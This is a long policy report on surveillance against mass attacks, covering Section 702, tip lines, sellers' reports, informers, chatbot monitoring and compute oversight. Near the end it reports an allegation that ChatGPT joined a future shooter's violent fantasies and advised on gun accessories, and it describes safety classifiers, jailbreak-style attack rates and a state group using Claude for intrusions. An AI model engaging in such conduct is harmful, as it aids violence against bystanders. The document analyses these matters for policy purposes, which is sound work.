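The FBI can also search the stored messages for a particular American. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes a 2023 case in which such searches helped agents disrupt a possibly imminent attack on infrastructure inside the United States. The attacker had researched particular sites, and agents intervened less than a month after first identifying him. The searches helped them keep up as he switched messaging services. The board was less impressed in its 2023 report, quoted by the Brennan Center, which found that the government could not name "a single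 criminal prosecution" that had arisen from searches for Americans' data.

The 2026 report concludes that the country is safer with Section 702, but only one of the board's five seats was occupied when it appeared. President Trump had pushed out the three Democratic members in 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes one critic who called it "a BethCLOB report". A spokesperson replied that staff published it under rules the full board had adopted. The objection is less serious because the conclusion is not new. Lawfare reports that the board's majority also found the country safer with the programme in 2023, while warning of "serious risks" to privacy.

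Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that collection can continue under orders the court had already issued. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that this authority runs out on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

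Some supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress took office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that one of them, the Democratic congressman Jim Himes, expected a very different law if they waited. Opponents wanted to require the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), Congress had not decided by 18 November whether to include a renewal in the defence bill.

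### How American terrorism cases began

Bergen and colleagues, at the think tank New America, started with terrorism cases rather than with a programme whose successes they could look for. They examined 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism since 11 September 2001, or who had died before being charged, and asked how each investigation began. All were linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups.

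| How the investigation began | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from family or community | 40 | 17.8% |
| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Report of suspicious activity | 19 | 8.4% |
| Other intelligence from the CIA, FBI and others | 18 | 8.0% |
| Routine law enforcement | 12 | 5.3% |
| Suspect publicised the activity | 9 | 4.0% |
| Section 702 | 10 | 4.4% |
| Bulk telephone records | 4 | 1.8% |
| NSA surveillance under an unknown authority | 3 | 1.3% |
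| Nobody stopped the plot before an incident | 12 | 5.3% |
| Unclear | 62 | 27.6% |

The four people in the telephone records row are Moalin and three co-defendants, all from one case. All the NSA rows add up to about 7.5%.

The 62 unclear cases make the NSA's share uncertain, particularly since American drug investigators have sometimes concealed the NSA-style analysis of call records used in their cases. If the NSA had started all 62, its share would be 35%. That is very unlikely, because the agency was looking for successes to publicise at the time. Without the unclear cases, its share is about 10%.

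The review covers only people in the United States and Americans overseas, so it probably undervalues Section 702, which the board found most useful against plots abroad. Like any sample of known plots, it is also biased, because an informant is more likely to meet someone who is looking for accomplices than someone who needs none.

### What cameras do to ordinary crime

Evidence on cameras is better because ordinary crime is common enough to count. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), the main meta-analysis, combined 76 evaluations from four decades of research. Crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The largest reduction, 37%, was in car parks. Vehicle crime, other property crime and drug crime fell, but cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. Cameras worked better when staff actively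 watched the screens and when authorities combined them with other measures.

This 13% reduction is worthwhile for the owner of a car park. A thief who sees a camera loses little by giving up, but someone who has spent a year preparing a massacre has much more reason to go on. Even if the same reduction applied to mass murder, 87 of every 100 attacks would still happen.

Cameras have helped after terrorist attacks. On 7 July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Cameras had filmed them on their way there, but an operator would have seen only men with rucksacks. Two weeks later another group's bombs failed to explode. The police published camera images of the suspects and had arrested the four would-be bombers by 29 July, which may have prevented a second attempt.

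For six months in 2020, Baltimore had a private company fly planes that could film up to 90% of the city at once. Each person appeared as a dot about one pixel wide. When somebody reported a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, analysts could follow the dots from the scene backwards and forwards in time until one passed a street camera or number-plate reader that might reveal who it was.

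The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluated the trial, but the conditions made its effects hard to measure. The planes flew only in daylight and suitable weather, so they missed the many shootings at night. The pandemic disrupted both crime and policing, and six months is a short time to compare how many murders detectives solve. The trial did not establish that the flights reduced crime, and the city did not continue them. In any case, the method begins with a reported crime, and the planes could not see indoors, where somebody would prepare a pathogen.

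Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, so police can use it before a crime happens. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police used it 203 times and scanned about 3.1 million faces. By the force's own count, this produced 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false, and led to 962 arrests. Eight of the 10 false alerts involved Black people.

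So more than 99% of the alerts were correct, a far higher share than in the earlier calculations about plotters, because the software was looking for particular faces and about one scan in 1,500 matched somebody on the list. The figures don't count the wanted people who walked past unrecognised. In tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 2023, the software recognised about 89% of volunteers on a watchlist at one setting. A stricter setting produces fewer false alerts but misses more people. At any setting, the software cannot recognise a plotter whose photograph is not on the list.

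### Whether this record applies to a catastrophic attack

In nearly all of these successes, investigators started with a lead, such as a suspect's telephone number, an al-Qaeda email account or a wanted man's photograph. The FBI did not know of Zazi until he wrote to an email account it already knew about, because he needed help with explosives. People who can get such help from an AI model, or who already have the training, have no reason to send that email. The monitoring that worked best against organised terrorism will therefore probably work least well against the lone attacker Bostrom fears.

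Surveillance could still matter a great deal if the first people to attempt mass murder with a new weapon belong to a group. Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members and bought equipment through front companies, so watching a few known members might well have led investigators to its chemical weapons. This is a good argument for following suspects' contacts more thoroughly, but doing so does not require a record of everybody's calls.

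Defenders of broader monitoring reply that every count of foiled plots is too low, because deterred plots leave no trace. Even people who do not fear punishment may wait or choose a smaller attack if they expect the police to stop them. Terrorists who avoid telephones also work more slowly. Osama bin Laden relied on couriers for years, which made it harder for him to direct al-Qaeda, although the CIA eventually found him by tracking one of them.

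Researchers can measure deterrence in car parks by comparing places with and without cameras, but catastrophic attacks are too rare for such a comparison. A decade without attacks is equally consistent with a system having deterred plotters and with there having been no plotters to deter. The argument that surveillance deters people is weakest for the American telephone records programme, which the government did not acknowledge until 2013, because people are unlikely to change their plans over a programme they have never heard of.

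## Relying on reports from the public, colleagues and sellers

Someone who plans mass murder alone may never contact anyone the police are watching, but will usually have relatives, colleagues and suppliers. Irving, who writes for RAND, describes a woman who called for help after finding her grandson's written plan to attack a school with bombs. Reports like hers need no new surveillance, because the person who notices is already there for other reasons.

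### How American mass-attack plots came to light

RAND has studied how often such reports lead the authorities to a plot. According to its *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit*, researchers searched 27 databases and the news for attacks and plots in American public places between 1995 and 2020 that endangered, or were meant to endanger, at least four people. They excluded gang violence and terrorism before 2002. Coders spent 20–25 minutes on each of 640 cases and recorded the clue that first alerted the authorities to each foiled plot.

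*Improving the Security of Soft Targets and Crowded Places* (Hollywood, Gierlack and colleagues, 2024) analysed 628 cases from this collection, including 326 plots that the authorities had foiled in advance. The first clue came from the public in 64% of the foiled plots, from investigations of extremism or terrorism in 24%, and from investigations of other crime or suspicious activity in 12%. When somebody reported a warning sign before an attack, the authorities stopped the plot more than 80% of the time.

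The National Institute of Justice, which funded the research, slightly overstates the result in *Five Things About Protecting Against Mass Attacks* (2023) by crediting public reporting with preventing almost two-thirds of the foiled plots. A tip was only the first clue, and investigators still had to act on it. Even so, the result is much more favourable to public reporting than the views of experts surveyed by The Millennium Project in 2013, who rated third-party reports less effective than monitoring purchases and communications. The experts were thinking of future attackers with far worse weapons, so they and the research could both be right. The methods also overlap, since monitoring purchases often depends on a seller noticing something odd.

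The 64% figure depends heavily on how many school plots the researchers included. Tips came first in more than 90% of foiled plots against schools and colleges, but in about half of the others. RAND stopped collecting school cases before it had found them all, and including the rest would have raised the overall figure. For an adult plotting elsewhere, "about half" is the better estimate. The share may be lower still for organised terrorism. In Bergen and colleagues' review of 225 terrorism cases, tips from family or community and reports of suspicious activity together started about 26% of the investigations, though the origin of many others was unclear.

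A plot counts as foiled only if somebody noticed it, and Hollywood and colleagues accept that other plots may have collapsed without anyone finding out. They also found that people with personal grievances were more likely to carry out their attacks than people with ideological motives, perhaps because those with grievances often told nobody. The 80% success rate is biased too, because it includes as successes some people who were reported but would never have gone through with an attack.

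Most of the plots involved guns, with explosives a distant second, and the pattern has continued. In *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, firearms featured in 69% of incidents and explosives in 23%. A microbiologist who grows bacteria doesn't alarm her colleagues the way a teenager who boasts about a rifle alarms his classmates, because they expect her to do it. A plotter's urge to tell someone may depend more on the person than on the weapon, in which case tips would help against pathogens too, but these data cannot show whether it does.

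### What school tip lines receive

Many American states set up anonymous tip lines after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, where an official review found a "code of silence" among students. *Bullying, Suicide, Substance Use, and Mass Harm* (Thulin, Goodrum and colleagues, 2026) counts 34 states with such a system.

North Carolina's line received more than 18,000 tips between 2019 and 2023. According to the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *Anonymous tip line flags thousands of firearm threats in schools*, one tip in ten concerned guns, and staff classified 51% of those as life-threatening. About 38% of the gun tips, roughly 700, concerned a possible school shooting. Sandy Hook Promise, the charity that runs the line, credits it with averting six planned attacks, or about one for every 115 of these tips. That rate is much higher than the one real alarm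 in 1,000 in the earlier illustration of a population-wide search, because students report people they know.

The charity itself counted the six attacks, and nobody compared these schools with similar ones that had no tip line. *Securing schools, protecting minds*, a review of research on keeping weapons out of schools, notes that the study relied on administrative records collected earlier for other purposes.

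But a tip line can be useful even if it stops no shootings, because tips may also lead to people who need help. Thulin and colleagues read a random sample of 2,739 North Carolina tips and found that 21% concerned suicide and 20% bullying. Only about 10% were irrelevant complaints, such as one about the car queue at school pick-up. The charity also counted 109 cases in which the line helped avert an imminent suicide.

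Colorado's line, Safe2Tell, is busier. Its *Annual Report 2024-2025 School Year* (2026) records 31,177 reports, 396 of them about a planned school attack. Half of those 396 arrived in September 2024, along with 1,423 duplicate reports. The Colorado Trust, a foundation that helped set up the line, attributes that month's record total to misinformation spread on social media.

Safe2Tell classified 2.2% of the year's reports, nearly 700, as false, meaning that somebody made them maliciously. A report made in good faith counts as "valid" even if investigators find nothing in it, so the 2.2% is not a false positive rate. Of 2,568 reports about school staff, for example, investigators marked 620 as unfounded.

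### Cases involving chemicals and pathogens

On 1 February 2011 Carolina Biological Supply, a company in North Carolina, told the FBI about an order for ten bottles of phenol, a common laboratory chemical that is also an ingredient of some explosives. The buyer, Khalid Aldawsari, was a Saudi student in Texas who wanted the bottles sent to a freight company. The freight company was also suspicious and called the police. Both businesses were unaware of a plot and knew only that a private individual wanted an unusual amount of a chemical delivered to an unusual address.

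FBI agents watched Aldawsari, searched his flat and found a journal describing his plans. They also found emails listing possible targets, including dams and the Dallas home of former president George W. Bush. They arrested him three weeks after the first report, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. He seems to have had no accomplices, so following known suspects' contacts would probably have missed him. But he had bought other ingredients two months earlier without anyone stopping him, and if he had already owned the phenol, the company would have had nothing to report.

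Sellers had less reason to suspect Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011 with a van bomb and guns. Breivik had rented a farm and registered a farming business, so he looked like an ordinary customer to the cooperative that sold him several tonnes of fertiliser. He also bought a small amount of chemicals from an online shop in Poland. Norwegian customs officers were taking part in an international programme to track ingredients of explosives. They gave the security service a list of the shop's Norwegian customers, including Breivik, but the service did not follow it up properly.

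An official commission concluded in 2012 that with better methods the security service could have become aware of Breivik before the attack, but it found no grounds for saying that the service could have prevented the attack. An officer who checked on him would have found a man with a farm, legally owned guns and no serious criminal record. The head of the service said soon after the attack that not even the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, would have caught him.

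The neighbours of Aum Shinrikyo complained about the cult for almost two years before it attacked the Tokyo subway. In the summer of 1993 people living near its Tokyo headquarters reported a foul smell. Health officials asked to inspect the building, but the cult refused, and the officials saw no grounds for forcing their way in. They kept a sample of fluid from outside the building, and years later scientists found anthrax bacteria in it. The cult had been spraying the bacteria from the roof, but had used a harmless vaccine strain.

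In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police focused their investigation on Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had called for help and whose wife was among the worst injured. The following month, villagers near the cult's rural compound complained of fumes, and by November police scientists had found residues of sarin in the soil there. The police were wary of interfering with a recognised religious organisation and lacked experience with chemical weapons. They planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but the cult attacked the subway on 20 March.

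In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced building rules for the small city of Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside, people were working in an unlicensed laboratory. Officials later counted nearly 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some with labels naming HIV, malaria and the coronavirus. The business sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests, and nobody has shown that it intended to harm anyone. Local officials struggled for months to interest federal agencies. Inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came in May 2023, and a congressional committee criticised them for relying on the labels instead of testing the samples.

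These people noticed an odd delivery address, a smell or a hose. None of them recognised a plot, and they could hardly have been expected to. The outcome depended on whether officials had the expertise to investigate and the legal power to enter the premises. The cases are also easier to judge in hindsight than at the time, because cities receive many complaints about smells unrelated to anthrax.

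### The European rules for sellers

The European Union has tried to make reports like Carolina Biological's routine. Since February 2021, an EU regulation has barred the public from buying the most dangerous ingredients of explosives above set concentrations, although countries can license some exceptions. Sellers must check a business customer's identity and trade, ask what the product is for and keep the record for 18 months.

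Shops and online marketplaces must report a suspicious purchase, or an attempted one, within 24 hours to a national contact point that is open around the clock. They must also report significant thefts and disappearances. The regulation lists grounds for suspicion:

- The customer seems unclear about the intended use or cannot explain it plausibly.
- The customer wants unusual quantities, concentrations or combinations.
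- The customer is unwilling to prove their identity or address.
- The customer insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

All of these concern the purchase, so a shop assistant does not have to judge the customer's religion or politics. Aldawsari's order would probably have met at least one of them. Breivik's fertiliser order might not have, because he had a registered farm and farmers count as professional users. The rules work best against impatient or careless plotters, and less well against someone willing to spend a year building a cover story.

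Sellers of synthetic DNA to American federal grantees will have a similar duty to report flagged orders, and AI companies have to decide when to tell the police about a user. The law can require these reports, but employees may still miss the warning signs. Governments can test whether employees notice them by sending pretend customers, as researchers have done with DNA companies.

### How tip systems fail

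On 5 January 2018 a woman who knew Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's national tip line. She described his guns, his threats and her fear that he would attack a school. Four months earlier, another member of the public had reported an online comment under Cruz's name about becoming a "professional school shooter". The FBI employee who took the January call found the earlier report, but she and her supervisor closed the matter without telling the bureau's Miami office. On 14 February Cruz killed 17 people at his former school in Parkland, Florida.

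The line was receiving well over a million calls and messages a year. About 150 full-time employees could spend 15 minutes on each of a million tips. It is harder to recognise the serious ones among thousands that sound similar, and then to make sure someone acts on them. RAND's *Building on Clues* recommended in 2010 that agencies check whether officers were properly pursuing first clues. The National Institute of Justice advises giving one person responsibility for each case, so that nobody can assume a colleague is dealing with it.

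American officials have also encouraged police officers and the public to report "suspicious activity", such as photographing a bridge, that may have an innocent explanation. Much of this information goes to fusion centres, where local and federal agencies share intelligence. A Senate subcommittee examined 610 draft intelligence reports from these centres, covering 13 months in 2009 and 2010. It found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. The Department of Homeland Security had cancelled 188 of the drafts before publication. In 2013 the GAO found that the Justice Department, which ran the national programme for sharing suspicious activity reports, was not measuring how the reports affected investigations.

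Such reports started some of the terrorism cases that Bergen and colleagues examined, so these reviews do not show that reporting is worthless. But a classmate who has heard a threat knows far more than a stranger who has seen a man with a camera. When the evidence is as weak as the stranger's, prejudice can shape whom people suspect. In 2012 police in Chico, California, filed a suspicious activity report on Wiley Gill, a convert to Islam, partly because an officer had seen what looked like a page about flight simulator games on Gill's computer.

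Prejudice also deprives the police of information. *Building on Clues* advises police to build good relations with local communities and avoid tactics that might alienate them. The relatives of a real plotter are often the first to notice a change, and they are less likely to report it if they expect the police to treat the whole family as suspects.

Malicious reports can be fatal. In December 2017 a man in California phoned the police in Wichita, Kansas, and falsely reported a shooting and hostages at a house there. Officers killed Andrew Finch, who was unarmed and had nothing to do with the dispute behind the call. An anonymous line protects frightened witnesses but makes such callers harder to trace. As a compromise, Colorado lets its attorney general disclose information when necessary to prevent imminent harm.

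### From reporting to informing

In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration proposed the Terrorism Information and Prevention System (Operation TIPS). It planned to start in ten cities with a million volunteers, including postal workers, lorry drivers and utility employees, who would report anything suspicious they saw at work. Volunteers who entered private homes for their jobs, such as meter readers, could have reported on places that police usually need a warrant to search.

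Civil liberties groups objected, and the Postal Service declined to take part. The Justice Department changed the plan to exclude workers who enter people's homes, but Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House of Representatives, led opposition in Congress, which banned the programme that November. This was barely a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many of the politicians who opposed the programme had supported other new security powers.

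East Germany had taken the idea much further through the Stasi's network of informers. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied how this affected the counties with the most informers. They counted only operative informers, who actively spied on people. In the 1980s these made up roughly 0.1% to 1% of residents, depending on the county. Simply comparing counties with more and fewer informers could be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more people where there was already more discontent.

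The economists therefore compared places on either side of the borders between East Germany's administrative districts. The Stasi's district offices had some freedom in how they recruited, and differences between districts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in informer density. The central government set most other policies, so conditions on the two sides of a border were otherwise much the same. After reunification in 1990, people on the side with more informers trusted strangers and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment, and these effects lasted for many years.

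This is unusually good evidence of lasting harm, though it compares places with more informers to places with fewer, not to places with none. It also cannot fully separate the effects of the informing from those of the punishments that followed, or from people's shock in the 1990s at learning from their files that a friend had been an informer. A school tip line is much milder, and the study gives no reason to expect the same damage from one.

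In 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described Nazer, an Iranian app that police and approved members of the public use to report women who travel in vehicles without a hijab. The user enters the number plate, place and time. The system then alerts the police and automatically texts the vehicle's owner a warning that the police may impound the vehicle if it happens again. In 2024 the authorities extended the app to cover women in ambulances, taxis and public transport.

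### What separates useful schemes from oppressive ones

Neither anonymity nor compulsion distinguishes repressive reporting systems from others. The Stasi's informers used code names, and Colorado's students also report anonymously. The law requires European shops to report suspicious purchases, while many people who report women in Iran presumably do so willingly.

What people report matters most. Whether the conduct suggests that somebody may get hurt is a better test than illegality alone, because some laws forbid harmless conduct, such as going without a hijab in Iran. Threats of a massacre and unexplained orders for explosive ingredients pass this test, but attending a mosque, criticising the government or breaking a dress code does not.

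How the reporter learns something also matters. A chemical supplier sees an order because the customer placed it. The Stasi, by contrast, instructed informers to gain people's confidence and pass on what they said, and Operation TIPS would have made telephone repair visits an opportunity to look for evidence. People can live fairly normally alongside someone who might report a threat, but that is much harder if any friend may have been assigned to inform on them.

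A tip proves little, so the response should be proportionate. In Colorado a team from the school district and the police looks into each report, and the most common responses include counselling, a call to parents and a welfare check. In Iran the owner of a reported car automatically receives a threat. A fair scheme should also let people challenge false reports and delete reports that turn out to be unfounded. American practice is weak on deletion, since agencies can keep suspicious activity reports for years after finding no link to terrorism.

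A scheme with these limits ignores lawful and ordinary behaviour, so it would have ignored most of what Breivik did. But the limits also make people more willing to report. Irving notes that people worried about a potential shooter are much more likely to talk to him themselves, or to do nothing, than to call the authorities. A grandmother, for example, has good reason to hesitate if she thinks the call will ruin her grandson's life over something he wrote in a diary.

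## Monitoring how people use AI systems

People sometimes tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend or a supplier, and the company that runs the chatbot can usually read these conversations. Its records might therefore expose a lone plotter whom wiretaps and tip lines miss, but they also contain the private thoughts of hundreds of millions of people who are not planning violence.

### From a message to a ban or a police report

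OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles misuse of ChatGPT. The company trains the model to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or plans that could help someone commit violence. It also uses automated systems to look for signs of misuse, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threats and fiction), reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files.

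Trained staff then read what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, because a pattern across several conversations can be worrying even when no single message is. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or ask for a deeper investigation. Investigators rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Banned users can appeal.

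A much higher error rate is acceptable in software that refuses requests than in investigations of users. Anthropic tested classifiers designed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they cut the success rate of simulated attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by about 0.38 percentage points. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 380,000 extra refusals a day. Most of those users would lose only a few minutes, but police visits to that many people would be unacceptable.

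The companies' threat reports give examples of what investigators find. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators compared a user's descriptions with public online activity and found similar tactics aimed at dissidents and critics around the world.

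In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to break into computer networks. The group had chosen about 30 targets and already got into a few. Over ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned the accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities.

These organised operations used the models repeatedly, so they left investigators a lot of evidence. Much less has been published on biological weapons, and most of it is the five cases that Anthropic described in September 2026. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they cannot report the ones they missed.

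Their statistics are not much help either. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, but it doesn't say how many users OpenAI reported to the police for planning violence. It does give the number of requests OpenAI received from governments, which the table combines with the previous half-year's figures from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

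| Type of government request | July–December 2025 | Of these, led to disclosure | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details without messages | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content, such as messages | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows the company to disclose user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that an emergency poses a danger of death or serious injury. The number of requests more than doubled in six months, but it is still very small for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

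### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system had flagged extensive activity in which she described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Mother Jones (2026), staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold. The Wall Street Journal first reported these events, and OpenAI later confirmed them. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The company closed the account. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that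 OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT with a second account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises later reporting by Mother Jones, which alleges that ChatGPT joined in violent fantasies with her and gave her advice about gun accessories in the months before the attack. If that is right, the model's refusals also failed.

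Nobody can know whether a report to the police would have saved the victims. RCMP officers had already gone to the household several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns that they later returned to the lawful owner. A report of violent conversations with a chatbot might have led them to seize the guns again, or it might have prevented nothing, like the two tips the FBI received about Nikolas Cruz.

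Families of the victims sued OpenAI in April 2026. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 more complaints, filed in September by people who were present at the shooting. British Columbia then sued over the company's failure to notify the police, according to *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (Rossland Telegraph, 2026). OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the families' and witnesses' cases because, it argues, much of the evidence about what caused the attack is in British Columbia, as are the police officers, mental health providers and school officials involved (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026).

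### Where to set the threshold

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). By then the company had loosened its criteria for alerting police. O'Leary's letter explains that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing, and that under the new rules OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

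The case of one user who turned out to be a murderer does not show how many other users the same rule would send to the police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the previous year. Osman (2026) reports that the company would not comment on the request, though Solomon said Altman had told him the reassessment was already under way. If OpenAI published the results, they would be the best available evidence of how many more users the looser threshold would send to the police.

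Suppose reviewers see 100,000 accounts with violent content each year, and 50 of these users will go on to attack someone.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Users reported to the police | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 15 | 40 |
| Other people among them | 985 | 19,960 |
| Share of reports that are right | About 1 in 67 | 1 in 500 |

The loose threshold catches 25 more attackers and exposes 18,975 more innocent people, or 759 for each extra attacker. This figure is more useful than the average of 1 in 500 because the choice is about the extra reports. At ten hours each, those reports would occupy about 110 investigators, whom a large country could employ. The decision depends more on what happens to the 759 people. Many people would accept the loose threshold to prevent a massacre if a trained officer telephoned those reported and then deleted the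 record. It is much harder to defend if armed police come to the door or the report stays on file for years.

Requiring the danger to be imminent suits shootings better than the weapons Bostrom fears. Even Van Rootselaar's attack came eight months after the first flag, and someone making a pathogen might need a year. By the time a pathogen attack is imminent, the plotter may have stopped asking the chatbot for help. For weapons that could kill thousands, a company could reasonably drop this requirement and look instead at how specific the requests are and whether the user could carry out an attack. Fewer innocent people ask for detailed help with a pathogen than write violent stories, so the lower threshold might expose fewer of them, though many of those exposed would be legitimate researchers.

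A company also has options between banning a user and reporting them to the police. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and may notify them if a teenager seems to be in acute distress. In April it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. A parent can often find out more than a company's reviewer can, but warning the household would help little if the parents were themselves the danger.

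### What Canada's lawmakers proposed

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposed a lower threshold for reporting users. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he accepts that, in hindsight, reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than only banning her. But he argues that too low a standard could expose users to police investigations over private conversations. The same rule would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and so to almost everything people write. He would make companies publish their criteria for reporting users and how many reports they make each year. If the criteria proved too strict, the government could help develop uniform ones.

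Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, largely follows this approach. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, companies would have to publish a digital safety plan that describes any procedure for telling the police about a risk of death or serious injury, and discloses how often they use it. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* notes that this requirement does not oblige companies to report anyone. A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of law firms. DLA Piper (2026) puts the maximum penalties at C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the most serious offences.

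Another part of the bill goes further and would require chatbot companies to refer users who express an intention to harm themselves or others to an appropriate crisis service. An Epoch Times opinion piece, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, objects that the bill does not define which services are appropriate, so they could include the police. A company facing a large fine might well report users when in doubt. The government's review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

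In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

### Models that no company watches

All these checks require a company that can see the conversation. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing how it is used. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists such models among the things that weaken the remaining barriers to biological attack. It adds that even the leading companies' safeguards are mostly voluntary in the United States and vulnerable to competitive pressure.

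In December 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by months. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index. If the gap is six months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a monitored model in January will be available in an unmonitored one by July. Monitoring by AI companies therefore gives governments time to improve vaccines, DNA screening and other defences, but it cannot keep an ability out of reach permanently while developers keep releasing comparable weights.

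Some users of open-weight models can still be monitored. The largest models need hardware that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could run the same checks as OpenAI. Smaller models run on an ordinary computer but are less capable. The people whom monitoring misses will tend to be careful and technically skilled, and are also the most likely to succeed with a difficult weapon.

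### Watching computing power

Governments could monitor the chips that AI runs on. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks, but using a finished one takes far less computing power. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so writing a million tokens takes about 2 × 10^17 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations is 500 million times as large. Monitoring computing power can therefore help identify who is building a powerful model, but not who is asking an existing model for help with a weapon.

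In the mildest version, cloud providers, which rent out chips, check their customers as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. A provider already knows who pays and how many chips each customer uses, so it wouldn't need to read anybody's data to notice an unknown firm renting 10,000 chips.

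A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that remotely supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Such a rule could reveal large-scale rentals that controls on shipping chips to China would miss. It mainly burdens data centre operators and their corporate customers. Because it targets Chinese AI development, it would do little to help find an individual plotter.

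Treaty proposals go much further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, countries would register and monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000, and would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. If each H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach that limit.

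Registering a cluster does not show what it is being used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips, comparing their fingerprints with the owner's records of the run. If a secret run used 1% of a country's chips, checking 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip from that run (1 − 0.99^300). This assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are. Companies and armies would also worry about exposing their secrets to inspectors, though most people would never be inspected.

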